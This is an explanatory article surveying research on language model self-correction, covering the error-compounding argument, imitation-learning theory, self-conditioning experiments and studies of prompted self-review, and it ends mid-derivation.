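# Can language models correct their own errors in general, or only where they have been trained to?

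## What self-correction means for a language model

In research on large language models, self-correction means that a model revises something it has already written to fix a mistake. Developers can train a model out of almost any particular error once they know about it. Researchers disagree about whether models also learn a general ability to find and fix errors, even on tasks where nobody trained them to do so, or whether each kind of error needs its own training data.

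### How a model writes and how developers train it

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It generates text autoregressively: the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the computation runs again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below, writes the probability of a text of T tokens as a product:

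P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it, including any mistakes the model has already written. The model cannot erase a wrong number in this procedure. It can only write more text, which may build on the number or retract it. According to an argument associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the chance that a text is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) points out that this is true only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one.

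In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it assigns a higher probability to the actual next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI written for policymakers, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. When Lambert gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

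In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses token by token. These examples tend to be clean, finished answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), a study of how models respond to errors in their own text, reports that the median response in four widely used fine-tuning datasets contains no correction markers (words like "Wait" or "However"). Such data therefore gives the model many examples of right answers but very few of someone changing their mind.

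Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Lambert thinks this mostly shapes style, with a smaller gain in capability.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs no human rater. The model attempts a question several times, an automatic check finds which attempts reached the right result, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times over the same questions. Because the check covers only the result, an attempt in which the model makes a mistake and fixes it gets the same reward as one with no mistake, and nobody has to write an example correction. If the attempts at a question all fail or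 all succeed, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. Lambert notes that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model is a model trained, usually by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, to write a long chain of thought first. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced an early reasoning model named o1, said that through this training the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". The scores in the announcement are for final answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, and the older GPT-4o averaged 12%. This gain could come from correcting more mistakes, making fewer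 in the first place, or both.

### A multiplication with one wrong step

Suppose a model has to compute 17 × 24. It splits 24 into 20 and 4, writes 340 for 17 × 20 and 58 for 17 × 4, and adds them to get 398. But 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408.

Detecting the error in 17 × 24 = 398 is easy, because 24 is a multiple of 3, so the product must be too, and 398 is not. This check shows that the answer is wrong but not which step caused the error. Locating the error means going back over the steps. The 340 is right and the 58 is wrong, but the final addition is correct for the numbers it was given, so a review of the last line alone would miss the error. Repairing the answer means both replacing 58 with 68 and changing the total from 398 to 408.

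In practice, a model can have some of these abilities without the others. It could recompute the product as 17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408 and get the right answer without locating the slip, though it would then have two results and need some reason to prefer the new one. It could also change a correct step instead of the faulty one. Changing 340 to 350 and keeping the 58 also gives 408, and an automatic check on the final answer would accept it.

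*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) uses the same division into detection, localization and correction. *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* (Tyen, 2024), a Google Research post, uses two parts, finding the mistake and correcting the output. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, describes a common pipeline in which a model gives an initial response, a model produces feedback on it, and a model refines the response. A single piece of feedback can show that there is an error, show where it is, or supply much of the repair, which is a reason to prefer the three-part division when reading experiments.

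It also matters whether the model made the error itself or experimenters injected it, for example by typing 58 into the model's working and having it continue from there. Injected errors are convenient because the experimenters know exactly where each one is, but they may not resemble the errors the model makes by itself.

### Where the feedback comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model's attempt to fix its response using only its own capabilities. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether or where it went wrong. It can come from a person, another model, a search engine or a program that runs code. If a model is only asked to check its work on 17 × 24, any correction it makes is intrinsic. If a teacher says the answer is wrong, the model no longer has to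 detect the error, and if a calculator shows 408, the model has the correct answer as well.

Experimenters can accidentally give a model external feedback. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so a model that had already answered correctly had no chance to change its answer. Without this rule, the reported gains disappeared, and the models they tested became less accurate when prompted to review their answers.

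Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that gains from external feedback need not show that a model can recognize its own mistakes. They had five models answer and then revise with no outside information, and the results depended heavily on the task. One task was SAT, where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Such an assignment can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Revision removed about 66% of the first-pass errors on average, and it changed at most 2.1% of any model's answers from right to wrong. On two benchmarks of harder reasoning and expert knowledge, it changed as many as 13.25% of answers from right to wrong.

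So intrinsic self-correction works on some tasks. It is less clear how far the SAT result generalizes, because the formula itself contains everything needed to check an answer. Kamoi and colleagues compare such tasks to having a strong external tool. The multiplication is a mild case of this, as the divisibility test shows, but a wrong date in a biography has no such built-in test.

### Three questions that share a name

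Kamoi and colleagues complain that papers often ask whether language models can correct their mistakes, without saying which ability they mean. The dispute over whether self-correction is general involves three questions that need to be kept separate.

Whether a model can fix a particular answer is a question about one response on one occasion, such as changing 398 to 408. A model that succeeds could have had any training history, including one in which its developers supplied a million corrected multiplications.

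Systematic correction means noticing and repairing errors across tasks, including tasks for which nobody supplied correction data. For example, a model trained on corrected arithmetic would show it by catching a meeting booked for two rooms at once. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use, makes this difficult. A model might overcome this difficulty through composition, which is solving a task by combining skills learned separately. A model that can work out a timetable, compare two entries and rewrite a line has the skills to correct a timetable, but it may not combine them.

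Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that corrects 398 in one conversation may well write 58 again in the next. Avoiding the mistake later requires either stored notes or a change to the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers gathering user feedback after release and making updates, often through continual fine-tuning and access to external databases. Such an update may be only a patch, a change that removes one known failure whether or not it helps with related ones. For example, training a model on the fact that 17 × 4 = 68 would be a patch, and it might not help the model calculate 17 × 6.

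Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A model could make the same mistake every day and correct it each time. After a patch, it could give 408 on the first attempt and still never correct anything.

### The two positions

On one view, a model needs training data for each kind of error it is to correct, because training fits the model to examples. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a defender of this view wrote that without examples of correct outputs in some region of inputs, one should not expect correct predictions there. Models can recover from small grammatical slips, on this view, because the internet has many examples of such slips followed by correct text. The same reasoning predicts more trouble with scientific papers, which present the finished argument and leave out the false starts.

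Some later evidence fits the view that models correct errors only where they have been trained to. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, describes fine-tuning methods as often limited by the scope and quality of their data. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors, followed by corrections, into worked solutions and trained a model on the results. The inserted errors covered the overall spread of real ones. The model learned to correct inserted errors reliably, but the ability did not carry over to its own errors.

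The opposing view is that correction is a general skill, which a modest amount of varied training brings out. On this view, pretraining has already taught the model to do arithmetic and compare two results, and has shown it many examples of people retracting things, but the model lacks the habit of applying all this to its own output. Lambert uses "elicitation theory" for the broader idea that training after pretraining amplifies useful behaviour the base model already has. *Self-Correction Bench* provides some support. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, models produced 179.5% more correction markers when an error came from outside than when it was in their own text, and adding the word "Wait" after a model's wrong output set off corrections. The paper concludes that the ability is latent. That seems right for repairing errors, but the evidence is weaker for detecting them, because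 a "Wait" that experimenters place after a wrong answer hints that the answer is wrong.

Lambert is also more cautious than the simplest version of this view. He says the improvements from reinforcement learning on checkable answers extend to "(some) domains the models have never seen", and he thinks the elicitation theory will probably hold only for lighter training, not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models. If general correction appears only after training on that scale, it may still be general, but the training it requires could no longer be called "modest".

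An experiment could test whether self-correction is a general skill or has to be trained for each kind of error. Developers would train one model on corrections in arithmetic, programming and chemistry, and train a copy on the same problems without the corrections. They would then test both on scheduling, for which neither had any correction data. If the first model fixed far more of its own scheduling errors than the copy did, that would favour a general skill. If it improved only in the three trained subjects, and scheduling caught up only after the developers added scheduling corrections, that would favour the view that each kind of error needs its own data. The developers would need to count how many wrong answers each model fixes and how many right answers it spoils, because final accuracy can also rise when a model makes fewer errors in its first attempt. Pretraining complicates the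 test because the text probably contains corrections of almost everything, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little developers disclose about their training. Small models and invented tasks give cleaner but less realistic tests.

It is quite possible that a model trained to correct its errors on some tasks will also correct them on similar tasks, but less reliably on tasks that differ more. In that case, the useful measurement is how many examples the model needs to learn to correct each new kind of error, and whether that number falls as training covers more kinds.

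Training data can be task-specific, which describes what they cover, and synthetic, which describes how they were produced. Arguments about training data often blur these two properties, but they vary separately in the fine-tuning studies that Kamoi and colleagues list. Self-Critique used human feedback on a single task, summarization. REFINER used synthetic data, also for its target tasks. SelFee used feedback written by ChatGPT across general tasks. *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, describes a plan by Kamoi's group to generate error annotations automatically on specific tasks where mistakes are easy to spot, then test whether training on them improves error detection on general tasks.

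Wu and colleagues used synthetic data and found that correction learned from inserted errors failed to transfer to the model's own errors. This is evidence against inserting errors as an easy way to make correction data, but it doesn't settle whether correction learned on one task carries over to another. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers could still achieve that, because although the text it trains on is also machine-made, the mistakes in it are the model's own.

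## The argument that errors compound

If a language model could never correct its own errors, long answers would almost always be wrong. Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a New York University debate in March 2023 that every autoregressive model is in this position. His argument has three premises:

- Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
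- This probability is the same at every position, and an error at one position makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- An answer that has left the set of correct answers never returns to it.

An answer of n tokens is then correct only if none of its tokens is an error:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01 and n = 100 this is about 37%. For n = 1,000, roughly a page and a half of text, it is about 0.004%. Better training lowers e, but halving it to 0.005 only means that the figure falls to 37% at 200 tokens instead of 100. On a slide quoted in PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he describes the redesign he wants as a system that searches for a good answer in an internal representation and only then turns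 it into text. He also concedes that the assumption that errors are independent is "a very strong assumption".

The formula looks less bleak when solved for length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write p for the accuracy of a single step and s for the chance of getting through the whole task without a mistake. The longest task a model can manage at that chance of success is then

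H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 50%, H is 69 steps when p is 99%, and 693 steps when p is 99.9%. The model can now do tasks ten times as long, although a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, the length of task the model can do grows exponentially. By early 2025, the evaluation group METR had found exponential growth in software tasks, with the length doubling about every seven months. So even if all three premises hold, whether models are "doomed" depends on how long their answers need to be and how fast e is falling.

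### A dispute about training data

Later in 2023, a LessWrong commenter called Razied gave the argument a different basis, in a summary that *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* reprints and answers. Razied was concerned that nearly all the text a model sees in pretraining was written by people, but in use, a growing share of the text it conditions on is its own output.

Razied's example was chess commentary. At some point ChatGPT would write something like "the queen was captured" when the queen was still on the board. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model has no examples of what should follow one. It carries on as though the queen were gone, which makes its next statements worse, and eventually its moves stop making sense.

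On this account, models would need training data that shows errors being corrected, and Razied thought there would never be enough of it. Someone would have to take every physics book, have a language model continue it from many different points, and get people to write corrections into the continuations. Razied expected the resulting dataset to be many times larger than the internet.

Others in the discussion found this far too pessimistic. One suggested that fine-tuning on around 50,000 varied examples of correction, or RLHF for the same behaviour, might be enough. Another thought that existing models could help write the examples. Neither offered evidence. The figure of 50,000 is plausible only if correction transfers between subjects, so that a model trained on corrections in physics and chess also corrects its mistakes when drafting a contract. Razied's much larger figure rests on the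 assumption that correction mostly doesn't transfer.

LeCun made a similar case in the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that developers can collect data for perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the rest are too varied to cover, and a system trained this way ends up as "a giant lookup table". He mentioned prompts where replacing a few words with their equivalents in another language turned a good answer into nonsense. This version of the argument is the view that each kind of error needs its own data, applied to prompts, and it doesn't depend on the length of the answer.

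Razied replied to the suggestion of 50,000 examples that imitation learning, the field that trains robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert, had already run into the same problem. A standard difficulty in that field is that recordings of someone driving well don't show how to get back onto the road. Razied said that teaching recovery had in practice taken much more data than the recordings of the expert, so a few examples of recovery wouldn't be enough.

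### What imitation learning predicts

Razied was referring to a paper on a method called DAgger, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It considers a learner that has copied an expert and errs with probability ε in the situations the expert gets into. Over a task of T steps, the learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes, rather than the Tε or so one might expect. It has roughly a Tε chance of making a mistake somewhere, and one mistake can put it in situations that the expert never showed it, where it may get all the remaining steps wrong.

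They cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In their formula, one wrong item makes each following item wrong until a second mistake cancels the first. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 and a sequence length of T = 100, a learner that always saw the correct previous item would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while one that worked from its own output would make about 4.7.

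DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, starts by training a learner on recordings of the expert. The learner then performs the task, and the expert states the right action for each situation it reached. These answers are added to the dataset, a new learner is trained on all of it, and the process repeats. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the learners reach, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows with T instead of T². But u can be as large as T when one wrong action ruins everything after it, and the bound then grows with T² again.

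This supports Razied's claim that clean demonstrations can prepare a learner poorly for its own mistakes, but it gives much less support to the claim about the size of the dataset. DAgger collects corrections only for situations that the learner actually reaches, and in the idealised case with unlimited data per round, the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. The theorem does not require the data to cover every possible mistake. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also trains a model on situations it has produced itself, but without an expert to supply the right next step.

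Later theory weakened the case against clean demonstrations too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied a learner that trains only on N recordings of the expert, with the logarithmic loss that language models also use. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's actual choice. Their main result assumes three things: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner uses the same weights at every step, and some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then falls short of the expert by no more than

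8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / N

where R is the total reward at stake in one run and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could have ended up with. The length T doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to one point, R equals T, so the shortfall grows with T and not with T².

The older analysis starts from the average error per step, while the newer proof bounds the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure the two are in identical situations, so this chance is the same on the expert's runs as on the learner's, and distribution shift does not increase it. Training on N complete runs reduces the chance to about log|Π|/N, however long the runs are. The proof counts the entire reward as lost after any departure, so the result does not depend on the learner recovering. LeCun's e, the error rate per step, can fall as sequences get longer rather than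 staying constant, because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from.

Foster and colleagues also proved that on some tasks no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, even with an expert who answers questions throughout. They still expect the expert to help in practice, and they construct a two-step task to show one reason why. The expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake there is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that can ask about its own mistakes needs only a handful of episodes, while one that has only recordings of the expert needs a number that grows with the complexity of the first action. They admit that the task is contrived, but it shows that learning to repair an error can be far easier than learning to avoid it.

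Foster and colleagues found that imitators of a simulated walking figure and of an expert at the Atari game BeamRider did about as well, relative to the expert, on long runs as on short ones. On a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the imitators did worse as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because longer strings need a more complex expert.

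Their assumptions fit human writing rather badly. People don't always continue the same opening in the same way, and for experts who vary like this, the quadratic dependence on length returns in the worst case. A language model also probably can't reproduce the process behind human text exactly, since that process includes everything the writers knew and saw. Rohatgi and Block (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, analysed learning without assuming that the model can do this. They compared the learner's error with that of the best model of its kind, and found that for next-token prediction the ratio can grow with length. In the worst case, it grows at least in proportion to length under any variant of the objective. Other ways of learning avoid this in principle, but the paper shows tradeoffs between the computation and the data they need.

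### Errors that are uneven or come in clusters

LeCun's formula also assumes that every token is equally risky. In practice, most tokens are easy. After "the United States of", almost any model will write "America". Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that the errors that matter occur at a small number of key tokens, perhaps 5 to 10% of the total, where the text commits to a fact or a logical step. If k of the n tokens are key tokens, they write

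P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest.

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the other tokens are never wrong. The chance of a correct answer is about 60%, compared with 0.004% when every token has a 1% chance of error. Nearly all of that gain comes from lowering the average error rate from 1% to 0.05%, since spreading the same 0.05% evenly over all 1,000 tokens also gives about 60%. As long as key tokens are a fixed share of the text, concentrating the errors in them makes no real difference, because the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.

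So the proposal depends on k growing more slowly than n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, reliability declines as a power of the length, which is much slower than exponential decay. If k stops growing, reliability levels off. Arbuzov and colleagues postulate this slow growth but do not measure it. They cite a finding that about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context, but if that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n. A proof twice as long probably has about twice as many steps that could go wrong.

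The objection that errors aren't independent is stronger. A model that makes a mistake at a key token tends to stay consistent with it, so errors come in clusters. Suppose a model makes an average of one error per 100 tokens. If the errors are independent, 37% of its 100-token answers contain none. If they come in bursts of ten, with an average of one burst per 1,000 tokens, about 90% contain none. At the same average error rate, clustering therefore leaves more answers entirely correct, but the wrong answers contain more errors, and the model isn't recovering during a burst.

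### Replacing "never recovers" with a recovery rate

In the 2023 discussion, a commenter whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as the writer Gwern rejected the premise that errors are permanent, calling LeCun "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works". A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. Its probability of being wrong can therefore rise and then fall, which is impossible under (1 − e)^n.

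One such case refutes the premise as a universal claim, but it doesn't show how often models recover. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, by Brando Miranda, proposes a simple model that includes a recovery rate, r. At each step the text is either on track or off track. It goes off track with probability e if it is on track, and comes back with probability r if it is off. LeCun's argument is the case where r = 0.

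In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If S is the share of steps on track, then S × e = (1 − S) × r, which gives

S = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, a typical error lasts five steps, and S stays at about 95% however long the text gets. By contrast, (1 − e)^n falls to 37% by step 100 and keeps falling. S drops to 50% if r is 0.01, and to 9% if r is 0.001. Slow recovery can therefore prevent collapse, as long as r is high relative to e.

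The 95% is the chance that the text is on track at a given moment, such as when the model states its final answer. The chance that the text contains no error at all is still (1 − e)^n. This hardly matters for a chain of thought, since the model can make errors in its reasoning and still write a correct answer. It matters more for a long contract or program in which every line has to be right, unless the model then writes a corrected version.

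Some errors also can't be undone. An agent (a model that takes actions as well as writing text) may delete the only copy of a file. If one error in a hundred is of this kind, exponential decay returns, but it is much slower. With e = 0.01, and r = 0.2 for the other errors, the chance of having avoided an irreversible error takes about 7,300 steps to fall to half, compared with 69 steps when no error is recoverable. Also, r is probably not constant, because the longer a mistake has stood, the more later work depends on it and needs repair.

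### Improbable text need not be false

Razied accepted that inner monologue refutes the claim that factual errors can only accumulate, but argued separately that the longer a model writes, the less probable its text becomes under the distribution of human text. Let p be the process that produced the human text and q the model. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability under p of about exp(−n × H(p)), where H(p) is the entropy of p, its average unpredictability per token. A typical text by the model has a probability under p of about exp(−n × (D(q‖p) + H(q))), where D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from p. If D(q‖p) + H(q) exceeds H(p) by τ, the model's text is exp(−nτ) times as probable as human text, a ratio that also shrinks exponentially with length.

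The algebra is correct, but it concerns the probability of a text, not its truth. Suppose human writers choose "large" over "big" 60% of the time and a model does so 40% of the time. Then τ is about 0.08 per choice. After 1,000 such choices, the model's text is less probable than typical human text by a factor of about 10^35, yet every sentence in it may still be true. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues more generally that we need a model only to write continuations that make sense, not to reproduce a probable long text. Razied's assertion that τ is always positive is also doubtful. A model that always picks the most common next word writes text more probable than typical human text, and that text can still be false because it can repeat common misconceptions.

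The remaining claim is that a model writing at length has to cope with text unlike anything in its training data. Experiments can test whether it does. A participant in the 2023 discussion proposed playing several games of chess in a row against ChatGPT to see whether its play got steadily worse, and Razied agreed that this would be a fair test. Razied also tried a single game between GPT-4, the newer OpenAI model, and the chess program Stockfish. GPT-4 made 24 legal moves, then lost track of its king and rooks and proposed three illegal moves. Razied thought this was a great improvement on the previous model, and by then no longer believed that such models were "doomed".

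### What happens when a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues ran a much cleaner version of such a test, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two turns are 88 and 57.

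The researchers tested models from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with between 4 and 32 billion weights, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. They also measured accuracy turn by turn, counting an update as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the task went on. Mistakes carried forward from earlier turns can't explain the fall, because this measure doesn't count them as new errors.

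The models might have been struggling with a longer conversation, or their earlier mistakes might have been causing new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length does play a part. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

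Larger models handled long tasks better but were no better at avoiding new errors after earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes, and got worse the more mistakes it contained. The researchers suggest that this comes from the same tendency that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The model predicts the most likely continuation of its history, so a history full of mistakes leads it to make more.

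These were injected errors, and models may react differently to their own. But hiding most of the real history had the effect one would expect if self-conditioning also occurs with a model's own errors. When a 12-billion-weight Gemma3 model could see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. (This works here because the next total depends only on the last one. Few real tasks are so forgiving.)

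Self-conditioning doesn't change (1 − e)^n, since that formula depends only on the error rate up to the first mistake. It does affect recovery, because if each visible error makes the next step more likely to go wrong, a model that has gone off track will tend to stay off track. For models that answer without reasoning first, self-conditioning is evidence of the downward spiral that Razied described.

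Running the Qwen3 models as reasoning models changed the result. At turn 100, they were about as accurate after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. But Gemma3 models prompted to write out a chain of thought still got worse as the errors in their history increased.

The reasoning models seem to have avoided the influence of past errors without looking for them. Sinha and colleagues inspected the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The software also removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the conversation, so the model considers each turn more or less afresh. This is useful and may be all that keeping a running total requires, but a model can't fix a flawed argument by ignoring what it wrote before.

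In another experiment, the researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested, including DeepSeek-V3, failed beyond about six words. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 per word added, and a lower rate per token, since each addition takes at least several tokens. But this rate includes only errors that remained at the end, and as with o1's exam scores, either a low e or a high r would explain the final totals equally well.

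The evidence from agents is rougher. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures on three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of them on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping task, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages rest on the researchers' own judgement, and repeating a bad plan is not quite the same as making a new mistake because of an old one.

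### Measuring recovery

LeCun's formula predicts that success falls towards zero as outputs grow longer, while the two-state model, which allows recovery, predicts that it levels off at r/(e + r). Miranda's post, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing this by collecting success rates at many lengths and seeing which curve fits better, with a success rate that does not depend on length as a baseline. The post reports no results. The systems it describes include a verifier, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, which rejects invalid steps so that the model can back up and try again.

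A verifier of this kind gives the model external feedback, so if success levelled off, the recovery rate would be that of the model and verifier combined. To measure the model's own recovery rate, researchers would have to remove the verifier and count errors and repairs separately.

The recovery rate r may also differ between tasks, so LeCun's argument bears on whether correction is general. If each kind of error needs its own training data, r will be high on tasks with such data and close to zero on others, where (1 − e)^n will remain a fair description. The long proofs that AI systems now write could hardly exist if e were 1% per token and r were zero, but they come from a field where developers can check answers and train on the results. If correction is a general skill, r should be well above zero even on tasks where nobody supplied corrections. It wouldn't have to be very high, since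 with e = 0.01, a recovery rate of 5% per step would keep a text on track 83% of the time.

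## Asking a model to review its own answer

The simplest way to help a model recover from a mistake is to ask it to review its answer. This requires no further training, so it tests fairly directly whether models already have a general ability to correct themselves. Researchers usually prompt the model separately for an answer, a criticism and a revision, and they can repeat the last two steps.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used the same model to write an answer, criticize it and revise it. Their prompts included a few worked examples in which each criticism picked out something specific and proposed a change. For a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, the model wrote that the loop was slow and suggested the formula n(n + 1)/2, then rewrote the program to use it. Each revision prompt also contained the earlier drafts and criticisms, and the process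 stopped after at most four rounds.

Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average when models reviewed and revised their own answers. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts, the share of concepts it included rose from 15% to 45%. In written conversation, judges preferred its revised replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. But on mathematics problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT got about a quarter of these problems wrong, yet it said everything looked good when reviewing 94% of its answers. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics grew to five points or more. The biggest gains came on tasks where a first draft could be dull or incomplete without containing a reasoning error.

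*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to repeated attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note about what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes the last few notes. This method scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It also completed 130 of 134 household tasks from ALFWorld.

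Each task used a different method to decide whether an attempt had failed. For programming, the model wrote and ran its own tests. In ALFWorld, a hand-written rule triggered a new attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent tried again only if its answer was wrong.

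### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues repeated experiments of this kind with and without the correct answers. The table shows accuracy percentages on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In the third column, the software stopped the review as soon as an answer was correct. In the last two columns, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

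| Model and test | First answer | Review with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When a model revises only the answers that the answer key marks wrong, accuracy can't fall, and it can rise even if the model has no skill at reviewing. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, so after a wrong first choice, up to two random guesses among the other four will find the right answer half the time. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the answer key.

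The drop to 38.1% on CommonsenseQA is probably partly due to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options in this test are often plausible, so a model told to find a problem can easily switch to one of them. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. Both models were still less accurate after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's losses were small, and with only 200 questions per benchmark, some amount to one or two answers. Llama-2 lost about 20 points or more.

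Huang and colleagues also objected that earlier studies had given review an unfair advantage in computation. Reviewing an answer takes several calls to the model, and a model can use extra calls to improve its accuracy without any criticism, for example by answering repeatedly and taking a majority vote. The researchers compared majority voting with a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers. On GSM8K, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate raised this to 83.0% using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses raised it to 88.2%.

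Some studies also started with poor prompts. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them. The criticism step did ask about missing concepts, and the share of concepts ChatGPT included rose from 44% to 67% over seven calls. When Huang and colleagues put the word "ALL" in the first prompt, the share was 81.8% after a single call. It fell to 75.1% when the model reviewed those drafts.

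Kamoi and colleagues found similar problems throughout the literature. In some *Self-Refine* tasks, for example, the first prompt contained examples with the wrong labels, while the revision prompt had the right ones. They concluded that no major study up to 2024 had shown that a prompted model could correct itself under fair conditions on general tasks, except for a few that are unusually easy to check.

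### When review raises accuracy

Suppose a model gets a share a of the questions right at first. Review then repairs a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. This adds (1 − a)f to its accuracy and subtracts ab, so accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)f > ab

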